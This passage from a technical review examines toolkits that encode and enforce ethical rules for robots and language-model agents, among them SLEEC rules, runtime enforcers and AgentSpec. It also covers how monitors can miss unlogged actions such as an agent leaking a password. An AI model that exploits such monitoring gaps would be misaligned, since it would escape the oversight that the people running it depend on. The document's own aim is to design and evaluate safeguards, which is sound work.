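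None of the other eight rules closes this gap. Rule S4 requires the robot to give a snack and inform a nurse when a patient's glucose is low, but only if the patient asks for food outside mealtimes. Rule S6 has the robot deliver a meal, but only to a patient who is ready. The remaining rules concern exercise sessions and requests for data.

Assadi and Inverardi consider "unless" ambiguous, so they recommend replacing it with an explicit "if … else" form. In that form, S5 would begin "if the patient is awake, remind the patient to eat", which makes it obvious that the risk of hypoglycaemia has no effect. Since SLEEC-TK's experts preferred "unless", a tool could let people write rules with "unless" and then show them the "if … else" version to confirm.

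A developer could repair the rules by handling the risk in a separate rule that alerts a nurse if a patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia. Because the model runs all rules in parallel, a patient who is awake would still get the reminder, and the nurse would get the alert.

### The exercise rule and the authors' reply

Rule S2 has a similar gap. When a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they want to continue. If they also have a physical problem caused by the exercises, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

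The robot's response to a physical problem therefore depends on what happened before:

| Patient who stops with a physical problem | Duty under S2 |
|---|---|
| did all the repetitions | show the next exercise after a minute |
| did too few, not yet encouraged | encourage the patient |
| did too few, already encouraged | suspend the session and alert a nurse |

De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot responds in proportion and checks whether a patient merely lacks motivation before it interrupts the session. They acknowledge that severe physical problems need a different response, but say that the robot's main mission logic should handle these, not the SLEEC rules.

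The reply is reasonable as a division of labour and could also cover S5, since the robot's listed capabilities include alerting staff when a patient's readings are abnormal. But the developer has to build and check that emergency response separately, because the SLEEC rules don't guarantee it.

The developer also has to make sure that the enforcer doesn't interfere with more urgent tasks, because the enforcer's tasks override those the robot had already planned. In the design as described, a meal reminder or a word of encouragement could displace a call to the nurse unless the developer gives emergency calls a higher priority.

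### What the interviews and tests could reveal

De Sanctis and colleagues first asked four experts to review the rules in interviews. All four work in computing and have published research on SLEEC rules. According to GSSI Robotics' *Replication Package*, the team chose them partly because of previous collaboration, and each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. None of their profiles mentions nursing, medicine or experience as a patient.

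The experts generally found the rules correct and effective, and suggested several changes. One expert proposed an extra rule for patients who complain of tiredness while exercising. The experts disagreed about whether withholding medical data unless the patient consents protects autonomy or just obeys the law, and the team adopted the legal explanation. People who treat diabetes might have asked different questions, such as what the robot does when a patient's glucose is falling.

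The team then tested whether the enforcer applies the rules correctly. They generated 750 tests by giving the conditions random values, and worked out the expected obligation in each from the rules and their formal semantics. The enforcer produced the expected obligation every time.

This is good evidence that the team translated the rules correctly and that the loop delivers the right obligations. It can't reveal a gap in the rules, because the expected answers came from the same rules. For example, if a patient is awake, not ready to eat and at risk of hypoglycaemia, the expected answer under S5 is a meal reminder, so the enforcer passes the test if it sends one.

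Rule S1, which governs the start of an exercise session, has another fault that such tests would miss. If a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask whether it may keep the door open. But under the rule's last defeater, the robot does nothing if "permission was not asked". Read literally, this condition lets the robot ask only if it has already asked, so it can never ask at all. Two further rules, which deal with the patient's answer, would therefore never apply.

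The word "not" is probably a slip. Without it, the robot would ask once and then let the other two rules handle the answer. The executable model may well contain the correct version, but the same wording appears in the paper and the replication package. Three of the four experts had helped revise this rule, so expert review doesn't reliably catch such errors either.

A more revealing test would use expected answers from someone who hasn't seen the rules. A nurse could read descriptions of patients and write down what the robot should do for each. Any difference from the enforcer's answer would point to a fault in the rules or to a disagreement worth discussing.

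### How long the robot waits

In the same 750 tests, De Sanctis and colleagues measured how long after a change in conditions the obligation reached the robot. They used a Turtlebot 4, a small wheeled robot with limited computing power, and ran the enforcer on a workstation connected to the robot by Wi-Fi. A test program supplied the conditions in place of the robot's sensors.

| Part measured | Average | 99% of cases within | Longest |
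|---|---|---|---|
| Whole loop | 76.1 ms | 93 ms | 104 ms |
| Analysis and planning, including the rule model | 43.6 ms | 56 ms | 297 ms |
| Rule model alone | 1.68 ms | 8 ms | 64 ms |

The longest analysis took more time than the longest complete loop because the two rows cover different events. Most changes in conditions produce no obligation, so they count only towards the second row. Most of the slow cases occurred just after the server started, so a developer could run a few dummy steps before the robot begins work.

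A delay of under a tenth of a second is negligible for reminders, doors and calls to a nurse. The figure excludes the time real sensors take to detect a problem and the robot takes to act. The team also ran 250 tests on a 2020 laptop and reported an average of 0.113 ms. They probably meant 0.113 seconds, since the rule model alone took longer than 0.113 ms on the workstation.

The rule model is fast because the monitor gives every condition a value, so the simulator only has to find the line that applies in each rule. Reasoning about SLEEC rules can be much harder in general. Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a duty follows from a set of rules is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

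To see how the delay grows, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 artificial rule sets, each with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 tests on each set. The time for the rule model grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, so doubling the clauses about quadrupled the time.

The rule model took less than 300 ms for about half of the sets, including sets with around 300 clauses, such as 15 rules of 20 clauses each. The largest set had 1,200 clauses. At the reported growth rate, it would take four or five seconds, which is too slow for a robot that has to react to people.

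Published rule sets are far smaller. The rehabilitation robot's nine rules have 23 clauses in total. Of the case studies by Feng and colleagues, the one with the most rules has 39, containing about 58 clauses. An artificial set of similar size took 15 ms on average. Speed is therefore unlikely to limit this kind of enforcer soon, unless developers combine rules for many different jobs in one model.

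### The trial on a humanoid robot

The team also connected the enforcer to ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics, and tested one of the nine rules, S2. The robot displayed exercises, asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue, and carried out the correct obligation for the conditions it was given. The trial shows that the enforcer can control a real robot's behaviour through its existing functions, but the team didn't measure effects on patients.

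The rule model supports time limits, but the ARI version doesn't yet, so it can't enforce the minute's rest in S2 or the five-minute limit for waking a patient in S5. A developer who moved S5 to this version would have to add a timer, or the nurse wouldn't be alerted when a patient doesn't wake up. De Sanctis and colleagues plan to add time limits using the waiting and timeout functions of the robot's operating software.

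## AgentSpec: the same tools applied to agents driven by language models

SLEEC@run.time can supervise a robot without information about how the robot's software makes decisions. This is useful because language models now drive many of the agents in use, and these agents have no readable program of beliefs and plans that determines their next action. Such an agent sends a model the user's request, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with the next action, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the record, and the cycle repeats.

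That rules out exhaustive checks like AJPF's. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, point out that model checking assumes a well-defined rule for what can follow each state, which these agents lack. Their behaviour depends on a mixture of prompts, tools, memories and workflows, as Barke and Murali (2026) explain in *Agents as Software*. An enforcer avoids this problem because it only has to check each action before the agent takes it.

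### A rule for bank transfers

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a rule language for such enforcers. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and one or more enforcement actions. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the language model proposes the transfer, AgentSpec intercepts it and runs a short function, `is_to_family_member`. If Bob is the user's son, the function returns true and the transfer goes ahead. If Bob is a new colleague, it returns false, so the agent pauses and asks the user to confirm.

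The rule depends on how somebody wrote that function. If the function only checks whether the name "Bob" is in a list of relatives, the colleague gets the money without confirmation, and someone reading the rule alone can't see the mistake.

AgentSpec offers four kinds of enforcement:

| Keyword | Effect |
|---|---|
| `user_inspection` | asks the user whether to continue |
| `stop` | ends the task |
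| `invoke_action` | carries out an action the developer chose in advance |
| `llm_self_examine` | tells the model about the violation and asks it for a different action |

The last option returns the decision to the language model, so `stop` is safer for an absolute ban.

AgentSpec's language has no operators for time, unlike Costantini's A-ILTL. A developer can still require that a login came before a transfer, because the function that checks a condition can examine the record of the run. But the requirement is then in the function's code, so a lawyer reading the rule won't see it.

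### Tests on code, household tasks and driving

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three agents, first with rules written by people and then with rules written by OpenAI's o1, an older language model.

| Agent | Dangerous cases | With rules written by people | With o1's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 750 instructions of 25 kinds | flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run | flagged 87.26% of risky code |
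| Household robot | 250 tasks | agent completed no dangerous task | stopped 95.56% of risky cases |
| Driving | 8 scenarios | car obeyed the law in every run | car obeyed the law in 5 scenarios |

AgentSpec flagged 333 of 422 programs, or 79%, although the paper reports that it stops over 90% of unsafe code. Most of the difference comes from two categories in which the agent wrote 58 programs without the flaw that the instructions asked for. Without those 58 programs, the rate is 91%. Most of the remaining misses were programs with side-channel flaws, which can reveal secrets indirectly, for example through timing. AgentSpec flagged only 3 of the 25 programs in that category. Wang and colleagues also inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them to be false alarms because the code was harmless.

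The household tests included an instruction to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The agent can find the mug, fill it and carry it to the laptop. When it tries to pour, AgentSpec checks a list of objects that are allowed to get wet, doesn't find the laptop, and stops the task. This rule alone prevented 96 of the dangerous cases. The rules reduced the share of safe tasks the agent completed from 58.62% to 54.26%.

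The driving tests used Apollo, which is conventional driving software, so they reveal little about language models. In all three domains, the human-written rules targeted the kinds of danger in the tests. The results show that AgentSpec can express and enforce useful rules, but they don't show what happens when an agent faces a danger that nobody described.

o1's rules were sometimes too narrow and sometimes too broad. They protected the system files named in its examples but not similar ones, and they didn't recognise that a kettle full of wine is unsafe to heat. One rule banned pouring altogether, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

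The household figures for o1 are also unclear. The paper describes 95.56% as both the rules' precision and the share of risky cases they stopped. But that share is normally called recall, which the paper gives as 70.96%. Depending on which figure is right, the rules missed either about 4% or about 29% of risky cases.

Checking a rule's conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, while the coding agent ran for about 25 seconds per task and the household agent for about 10. These figures exclude any wait for a user's answer or a model's second attempt.

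### An agent that keeps its email rule and leaks a password

Like Costantini's meta-rules, AgentSpec allows any action that no rule covers. Barke and Murali illustrate the danger with an agent that must reply to emails from ABC, unless ABC is a no-reply address. Its monitor records only two kinds of event, reading an email and sending one. This run satisfies the rule:

| What the agent does | What the log contains |
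|---|---|
| reads an email from ABC | read email from ABC |
| leaks a password | nothing |
| replies to ABC | send email to ABC |

The monitor works as designed, but its design includes no way to record a leak. One remedy is to reverse the default and allow only approved actions. Barke and Murali suggest "capability permissions", which grant an agent a class of actions, such as reading and answering emails. A monitor could then flag the leak as outside that class, even if nobody had thought about passwords. This requires the monitor to receive every action the agent takes, including kinds its designer didn't define.

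Permissions would not stop the agent from putting the password in its reply, because reading and replying are both allowed. A developer would also need a rule about where information comes from. Barke and Murali list one that would apply here, which forbids any outgoing message derived from a confidential source. This rule is difficult to enforce because a language model may paraphrase what it has read, and the monitor would have to recognise the paraphrase.

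### One run, two logs, opposite verdicts

A monitor checks a log of the run, and developers can log the same run in more than one way. Suppose an agent acquires a file and delegates some work on it to a sub-agent. The rule is that nobody may acquire a file twice without a release in between. Barke and Murali note that the log could place the first agent's release either before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes:

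| Event | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent acquires file | agent acquires file |
| 2 | agent releases file | sub-agent acquires file |
| 3 | sub-agent acquires file | sub-agent releases file |
| 4 | sub-agent releases file | agent releases file |
| Verdict | rule kept | rule broken at event 2 |

Both logs describe the run reasonably, but they differ on whether an agent still holds a file it has handed to a sub-agent. Barke and Murali propose defining the translation from runs to logs as carefully as the rules. Here, the developer could add an event for lending a file and state who may use it during the loan.

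A monitor that records only tool calls and messages to users largely avoids this ambiguity. But it can't check rules about delegation or memory, which matter more as agents divide work among themselves.

### Conditions that a language model judges

A cooking agent with the rule "never serve rotten food" needs a way to decide what is rotten. The developer can ask a language model to judge each item, or have a model write a function in advance, as Wang and colleagues did with o1. A person can review the function, but it may omit cases, as with the kettle of wine. A model that judges each item can handle foods nobody listed, but it may judge spoiled fish to be fresh, and the monitor will then let the agent serve it.

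Meanings also depend on context. Barke and Murali give the example of a "busy intersection", which means something different in rush hour than at two in the morning. They propose that researchers develop "natural-language theories", sets of such everyday terms with explicit relations between them. One relation might be that nothing can be both rotten and safe to eat. A checker could then detect that a model had labelled the same fish both rotten and safe, but not which label was wrong. Barke and Murali know of no general framework that does this yet.

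### Checking a program that changes while it runs

An agent driven by a language model can revise its memory, plans, instructions or code as it works, so a proof completed before deployment may no longer apply, as with Costantini's learning agents. Barke and Murali still recommend checking whatever exists before deployment. For example, a shop's agent may have instructions to issue refunds but no tool that shows whether a returned item has arrived. A developer can find that gap without running the agent.

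During the run, a monitor can track which facts the agent has established. In the refund example, the monitor has recorded that the customer is logged in, that order 4821 exists and that the customer hasn't sent the item back. When the agent tries to refund $127, the monitor blocks it, because the item must arrive before a refund is allowed. The agent then makes a new plan and asks for confirmation of the return.

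The agent can recover in this case because the monitor acted before any money moved. Nobody can recall a sent email or a disclosed secret, so checks on such actions must run before the agent acts. Facts can also go out of date, so an agent that found a free calendar slot early in a long conversation should check it again before booking. Barke and Murali's essay sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments on these proposals.

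*Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks each plan as a whole. A language model writes the plan as a set of states with conditions for moving between them, and an automatic prover checks it against the rules before the agent uses any tool. A monitor then blocks violations while the agent carries out the plan. This restores proof before the agent acts, but each proof covers only one plan. The proof depends on each tool behaving as described, and the prover may not finish.

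Plan length also limits verification. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that current verifiers can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions in restricted settings such as customer service, but that existing methods cannot handle plans of 50 to 500 or more actions, which are common in software engineering.

If the model writes its plan in ordinary language, the plan has to be translated before a checker can use it, and any proof about the plan depends on the accuracy of that translation. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) used GPT-5 to turn plans into formal models and temporal logic for a model checker. On a simplified set of test plans, the method scored 96.3% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed faults and false alarms.

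Where proof isn't possible, developers can test the agent in realistic scenarios. Tuan and Sanyal generated tests for banking, insurance and healthcare agents from structured descriptions of each industry's regulations. The tests covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for tests based on imagined types of user. They also covered more than tests produced by simply prompting a model, but that difference was not statistically reliable.

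### A language model that reads and a BDI agent that decides

Another approach keeps a BDI agent in charge and gives the language model a smaller job. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) uses a BDI agent for a system's main decisions, partly because AJPF can check the code that will actually run. Little work has integrated language models into established agent toolkits, according to *astra-langchain4j* (2026).

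*Let Me Talk to You!* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) presents ChatBDI, which lets people talk to existing BDI agents without changing the agents' source code. ChatBDI first collects the expressions an agent uses in its beliefs and plans. When a user types a sentence, it finds the expression closest in meaning. If nothing is close enough, it tells the user it didn't understand. Otherwise, a language model classifies the sentence as a statement, a question or a request, and fills in the details. The agent receives an ordinary formal message and decides what to do with it.

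The translation was often wrong in tests on statements and questions from ten domains:

| Part of the translation | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| closest expression | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| type of message | 63.6% | over 90% |
| exact content | 25.2% | 45% |
| type and content both right | 17.5% | not stated |

Gatti and colleagues used small models that run on a laptop. Some of the errors involved only capital letters or quotation marks, but others were more serious. For example, one sentence contained the word "tell" but was a question, and the model classified it as a statement.

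This kind of error could mislead the travelling agent. Suppose its user types "Tell me if I have a ticket", and the translation turns this into the statement `has_ticket`. The agent adds the statement to its beliefs and boards the train. A proof that it never boards without believing it has a ticket would still hold. Jason, the BDI language behind ChatBDI, records the source of each belief, so the developer could guard against this by having the boarding plan accept a belief about tickets only if it came from the railway's system.

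Some designs use the language model to help make the agent's decisions. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which developers write plans in a restricted form of ordinary language and a language model determines whether each plan's condition follows from the agent's beliefs. People can still read the plans, but proving which one the agent will choose requires an assumption about the model's output.

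### When the conversation leaves the script

*Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) adds language models to Lilobot, a BDI agent that plays a bullied child so that trainee helpline counsellors can practise. One component matches the trainee's message to one of 38 known intents. The BDI rules then update the child's beliefs and goals and select four example replies. A language model writes a new reply in their style.

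The language model recognised all 14 intents in a set of 12 messages, compared with 12 for the older rule-based system and 13 for the median human coder. In a second study, 37 people acted as counsellors with both versions. They found the new one more believable and had a more positive attitude towards it. The evidence that it was more engaging was weaker.

If no intent matches, however, the system uses what Al Owayyed and colleagues call a "bypass", in which the language model replies directly, without example replies from the BDI rules. A guarantee about those rules therefore doesn't cover the bypass, which handles the messages that nobody anticipated. The studies assessed whether replies made sense and how people felt about the agent, but not whether the bypass respected any ethical constraint. Where a wrong answer could hurt someone, a developer could send bypass replies through an enforcer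 or replace them with a fixed response.

### A language model that writes new plans

BDI agents normally fail when they have no plan for a goal. Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, let such an agent ask a language model for new plans, which it adds to its library. The model receives the agent's goals, beliefs, existing plans and available actions. In their example, an agent on a grid wants to reach its home but has no plan for doing so. A good answer would contain three plans:

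1. If the object is here, do nothing.
2. If the object is in a neighbouring square, move there.
3. Otherwise, pick a random free direction, move, and try again.

The third plan includes a new goal, picking a random free direction, so the agent also prompts the model for a plan to achieve it. The plans work for any object, and a person can read them. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) finds that most systems of this kind instead produce plans as ordinary text, which is harder to verify.

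Ciatto and colleagues allow generated plans to introduce new goals and beliefs but not new actions. If the system enforces this restriction, the agent can't acquire a physical ability that its programmers never gave it. But it can still combine its existing actions badly. An agent following the third plan could wander for a long time without finding home, and a new travel plan might include "catch train" without a ticket check.

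A proof about the original plans doesn't cover the added plans, and rechecking the whole agent with AJPF while the agent is running could take too long. A `solve_not` rule like Costantini's would still stop the agent from boarding without a ticket when it follows the new travel plan.

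## What the toolkits share, where they differ, and how a developer would combine them

A developer who wants to check an agent before deployment and supervise it afterwards needs more than one of these kits.

| Kit | Who writes the constraints | Logic or notation | What it checks | When | On a violation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costantini's toolkit | programmer | Prolog-style rules with interval temporal logic | the agent's own actions, goals and history | while running | blocks the action or runs a repair | speed test on a queue of requests |
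| MCAPL | programmer | temporal logic with beliefs, goals and actions | every choice the agent could make | before deployment | returns a run that breaks the property | proofs about an aircraft agent and a robot's ethical layer; small robot trials |
| JUNO | programmer, later also users | causal models with utilities, plus MCAPL's logic | whether each action is permissible | both | rules out the action | proof about one smart home |
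| LogiKEy | logicians, lawyers and ethicists together | deontic logics inside higher-order logic | a theory's consistency and consequences | before deployment | returns a contradiction or counterexample | worked cases; student courses |
| SLEEC-TK and LEGOS-SLEEC | lawyers, ethicists, engineers | "when … then … unless" rules | faults in the rules; SLEEC-TK also checks a robot's design | before deployment | returns the clashing rules and a sample run | expert trials with 199 and 233 rules |
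| SLEEC@run.time | the same people | the same kind of rules, as an abstract state machine | which duties apply now | while running; rule checks beforehand | sends the robot the required action | 750 generated tests; one rule on a humanoid robot |
| AgentSpec | developer or language model | trigger, conditions and response | each proposed action or change of state | while running | stops, asks the user, substitutes an action or asks the model again | tests on coding, household and driving agents |

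Every toolkit lets people read and change the constraints without rewriting the code for the agent's ordinary work. Each also depends on someone deciding which sensor readings count as "asleep" or "in danger".

### Choosing a design

A developer can examine a filter, such as Costantini's `solve_not` rules, separately from the agent's plans. This makes a filter easier to check than a full ethical reasoner, such as ETHAN or JUNO, which picks the action itself. But a filter needs a safe action to fall back on. A payment agent can withhold the payment, but a medication reminder can't safely default to silence, because a missed reminder may harm the patient. SLEEC@run.time can add a required action but doesn't weigh alternatives, so the people writing its rules must settle each conflict in advance.

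Monitors inside and outside the agent catch different faults, so a developer can use both where mistakes would be serious. The monitors should use different data, because two that rely on the same faulty sensor will fail together.

Editable rules let a household or a hospital ward adapt its agent, but a proof covers only the rules that were checked. Many adaptations don't require a new rule. If the developer makes a preference a yes-or-no input, AJPF checks both values, so the user can later switch the preference without invalidating the proof. New deadlines, actions and exceptions need new checks.

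Blocking suits actions that can't be undone, such as sending a message. It can't make an agent do anything, so an unmet duty to act needs a repair: a retry, a different action or a call to a person. The repair can also break a rule, so the developer should check it as they would any other action.

### The parts of a complete toolkit

Each part of a complete toolkit produces something that the next part needs.

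| Part | What it hands on | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation method | rules in ordinary language, the reasons for them, and what the agent can sense and do | Townsend and colleagues' five stages |
| Rule editor | formal rules and definitions of their terms | SLEEC-TK |
| Rule checker | rules without known conflicts, or a run to discuss | SLEEC-TK, LEGOS-SLEEC, LogiKEy |
| Agent checker | a proof and its assumptions, or a failing run | AJPF |
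| Test generator | inputs with expected results | SLEECinFRET |
| Monitor and enforcer | a log of duties, actions and interventions | DALI, SLEEC@run.time, AgentSpec |
| Explanation tool | the beliefs and rules behind an action | the ethical black box on Bremner and colleagues' robot |
| Change record | the checks to repeat after a revision | none that works well |

A single toolkit can automatically convert the output of one step into the input for the next. For example, SLEEC-TK, by Getir Yaman and colleagues, generates the input for its model checker whenever someone saves a rule file. A developer who combines toolkits usually has to translate between them by hand.

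No kit supplies a good change record, which would link each rule to every proof, test and monitor based on it. The rules for the home-assistance robot ALMI show why this matters. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) takes them through five stages, from listing the robot's capabilities to verifying its design. One rule requires ALMI to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, but forbids the call for four minutes if the person doesn't assent.

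SLEEC-TK's method shows that this ban can conflict with a duty to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. LEGOS-SLEEC's method also reveals that the robot would not call for an unconscious person, because they can't assent. Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban to one minute and limit it to responsive people, so the robot must now detect responsiveness.

The second repair is missing from both the run-time guard and the verification example. The guard they describe for the new rule still blocks the call unless the person assents, apart from an exception for higher-priority triggers such as smoke alarms, and the example uses the old rule. They may only have simplified the description, but a change record would reveal both mismatches. Calinescu and colleagues list two related problems as open: tracing ethical concepts down to an agent's low-level actions, and keeping formal guarantees when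 the rules change during use.

### A medication reminder: from sentences to plans

Consider an invented agent that reminds one person at home to take their pills. It can tell whether the pill box has been opened, whether the user is asleep and whether they have switched on a privacy setting. It can speak, keep a log, message a carer and phone a nurse. The user, the carer, a nurse and the developer agree on three rules:

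1. Remind the user when a dose is due, but don't wake them.
2. Tell the carer if the user still hasn't taken the dose an hour later.
3. Don't tell the carer about a missed dose if the privacy setting is on.

The developer writes them as SLEEC rules. The event `DoseMissed` occurs an hour after `DoseDue` if the box has stayed shut. The third rule has a time limit because bans in SLEEC need one.

```
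M1 when DoseDue then Remind within 5 minutes
     unless asleep
M2 when DoseMissed then TellCarer within 30 minutes
M3 when DoseMissed and privacyOn
     then not TellCarer within 60 minutes
```

SLEEC-TK would report that M2 and M3 conflict. If the user misses a dose at 10:00 with privacy on, the agent must tell the carer by 10:30 but must not do so before 11:00. The group decides that privacy comes first for ordinary pills. If missing a dose is dangerous, the agent phones the nurse regardless of the privacy setting.

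```
M2 when DoseMissed then TellCarer within 30 minutes
     unless privacyOn then LogDose within 30 minutes
     unless critical then CallNurse within 10 minutes
```

A second check, with LEGOS-SLEEC, would find a subtler conflict. Suppose the user misses an ordinary dose at 10:00 with privacy off, and the agent hasn't yet messaged the carer. At 10:10 the user misses another dose with privacy on. M3 forbids the message until 11:10, but the first missed dose requires it by 10:30. This user's doses are always at least an hour apart, so the developer rules the case out and records the spacing as an assumption.

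ALMI's repaired rules have a similar gap. If the robot still hasn't called 90 seconds after a smoke alarm and then finds a responsive person who refuses help, the ban lasts until 30 seconds after the deadline. The run-time guard avoids this by giving the smoke alarm priority, which the written rules don't do.

The nurse also worries that the user might sleep through a critical dose. The developer states this as behaviour that the rules should prevent:

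```
exists DoseDue and (asleep and critical)
  while not Remind within 60 minutes
```

LEGOS-SLEEC would show that M1 allows it. The group adds `unless critical then Remind within 5 minutes` to M1, so the agent now wakes the user for critical doses.

Next comes the agent's own program. It has three plans for a missed dose and takes the first one that is usable.

| Order | Usable when | Action |
|---|---|---|
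| 1 | privacy is on | log the dose |
| 2 | the dose is critical | phone the nurse |
| 3 | always | message the carer |

The developer asks AJPF to prove that the agent phones the nurse whenever it believes that the user has missed a critical dose:

`□(B(reminder, critical_dose_missed) → ◇A(reminder, call_nurse))`

AJPF would return a run in which the user misses a critical dose with privacy on and the agent only logs it. Swapping the first two plans fixes this. The formula leaves out the ten-minute limit, so tests and a monitor have to cover it.

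### What changes when a rule moves between tools

The developer now wants to generate tests with SLEECinFRET and perhaps enforce the rules with SLEEC@run.time. Both tools accept rules of M2's form but, like Troquard and colleagues, apply a later exception only if the earlier ones also hold. In SLEEC-TK and Feng and colleagues' LEGOS-SLEEC, the last true exception takes precedence.

| Privacy | Dose | SLEEC-TK, LEGOS-SLEEC | SLEECinFRET, SLEEC@run.time |
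|---|---|---|---|
| off | ordinary | tell carer | tell carer |
| on | ordinary | log dose | log dose |
| off | critical | phone nurse within 10 minutes | tell carer within 30 minutes |
| on | critical | phone nurse within 10 minutes | phone nurse within 10 minutes |

In the third row, a user who left privacy off gets slower help than one who switched it on. A syntax check wouldn't catch this, since the rule is valid under both readings. The developer can make the readings agree by adding the later condition to the earlier exception:

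```
M2 when DoseMissed then TellCarer within 30 minutes
     unless (privacyOn or critical) then LogDose within 30 minutes
     unless critical then CallNurse within 10 minutes
```

If the dose is critical, both exceptions now hold, and both readings lead to the nurse. In a longer rule, each exception needs the conditions of all later exceptions.

A rule without a deadline can also mean different things. Feng and colleagues omit a time limit when it is zero, so `then Remind` means "remind at once". In SLEEC-TK, the same words allow the reminder to come at any later time. It is safer to write out every deadline.

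Bans can also become ineffective, because SLEEC@run.time models obligations as named capabilities and its simulator cannot detect that two of them are opposites. De Sanctis and colleagues therefore add a separate statement that the robot must never be required to open and close the door at the same time. For the reminder, the developer would need a similar statement about telling and not telling the carer.

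AgentSpec has neither deadlines nor "unless", so each row of the table would become a separate rule, and the timer would have to run outside AgentSpec. A rule that AgentSpec checks before an action can't detect that the agent has failed to propose a phone call. The developer would have to trigger the rule from a change of state, such as the timer running out, and use `invoke_action` to make the call.

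As a safeguard, the developer can keep one master version of each rule and a table of agreed cases like the one above. After each translation, the developer runs all the cases in the new tool and compares the answers.

### The reminder in use

SLEECinFRET would split the reworded M2 into three requirements. The one about critical doses simplifies to "if the user misses a critical dose, phone the nurse within ten minutes". In one generated test, the user might miss a critical dose at minute 0 and the agent might not phone the nurse by minute 10, with a violation as the expected result. The developer gives the agent the same missed dose and checks that it phones the nurse in time.

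The developer also installs a monitor outside the agent. It reads the pill box and the phone's call log instead of the agent's beliefs. In the style of Costantini's notation, its main check is:

```
critical_dose_missed at T :
  EVENTUALLY(T, T+8min) nurse_answered ÷ phone_night_service
```

The limit is eight minutes, so the repair has two minutes to work. The repair phones a nursing service because messaging the carer could break M3. One evening, the log reads:

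| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:00 | user has missed a critical dose; privacy is on |
| 18:01 | agent phones the nurse; nobody answers |
| 18:08 | monitor finds no answered call and phones the night service |
| 18:09 | night service answers |

The agent followed M2 as written, because M2 requires only a call, not an answer. The monitor enforced a stricter rule than the group had agreed to, so the developer should ask the group whether to change M2.

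A month later, the carer asks for fewer messages. To let the agent combine several missed doses in one message, the group wants to extend M2's first deadline from 30 to 90 minutes. This affects most of the earlier work:

| Item | Recheck? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| M2 against M3 | yes | the longer deadline can overlap with the next dose |
| whole rule set | yes | a fault may involve more than two rules |
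| assumption about spacing | yes | an hour between doses is no longer enough |
| AJPF proof | yes | the agent needs a new plan for waiting |
| tests | yes | some expect a message by minute 30 |
| monitor | yes | any check with the old deadline would raise false alarms |
| user's privacy choice | no | the checks covered both settings |

The first recheck would find a conflict between rules. Suppose the user misses a dose at 10:00 with privacy off, and the agent waits in case there is another to report. At 11:10 the user misses a second dose with privacy on. M3 forbids any message until 12:10, but the first missed dose requires one by 11:30. The group would have to decide whether switching on privacy also covers doses missed earlier, which nobody had considered. Until they decide, the developer should keep the old deadline.

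The developer should also avoid installing a new version while a duty is pending. If the user misses a dose at 10:00 and the new rule arrives at 10:20, it is unclear which deadline applies.

### How the cycle fits IEEE 7000

Organisations can place this work within a wider process such as IEEE 7000 (*Standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design*, 2022), which describes how to consider ethical values while exploring and developing a product. The person who wrote the standard's first draft explains in Technology and Society that one goal was a single product roadmap containing both functional and ethical requirements. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, introduce the main steps and report that various case studies have tested the approach.

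The standard traces values through the concept of operations, the ethical requirements and a risk-based design. For the reminder, the concept of operations would describe the home and the people involved. The group would identify values such as health and privacy and prioritise them. M1 to M3 would be ethical requirements, and the outside monitor and the call to the nurse would be responses to risk.

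IEEE 7000 provides a management process, whereas the toolkits provide rules precise enough for a computer to check. The missing change record could connect the two. A developer who already traces M2 back to the values behind it could add its proof, tests and monitor to the same record. When the group changes M2, the record would then show which values the change could affect and which checks to repeat.

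### Evidence from combined use and from developers

Researchers have combined some of these tools in pairs. JUNO uses HERA with AJPF, Ferrando and colleagues' cruise-control example pairs AJPF with a monitor, and Calinescu and colleagues apply two rule checkers to ALMI. Outside ethics, *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes software that translates one robot design for two model checkers, runs both and reports the results. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) argues that combining verification methods becomes more important as robots grow more complex, citing a robot that removes space debris. But none of the studies of the seven kits tests one agent through the whole cycle.

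They also include no trial in which working developers outside the research teams built an agent with a kit. Feng and colleagues' eight rule writers included three engineers, but all eight were co-authors of the paper. In AgentSpec's coding tests, the "users" who inspected risky programs were its authors. The participants in LogiKEy's course were students, and those in SLEEC@run.time's interviews were academic experts. Nobody has therefore measured how long the work takes an ordinary development team, or which mistakes the tools would help it avoid.

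In seven of Feng and colleagues' nine case studies, fixing the rules meant adding events or measures, 15 in total. Some additions of this kind require a new sensor or function, as with ALMI's test for responsiveness, so a team should check its rules before settling on hardware.

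## What assurance a toolkit can and cannot give

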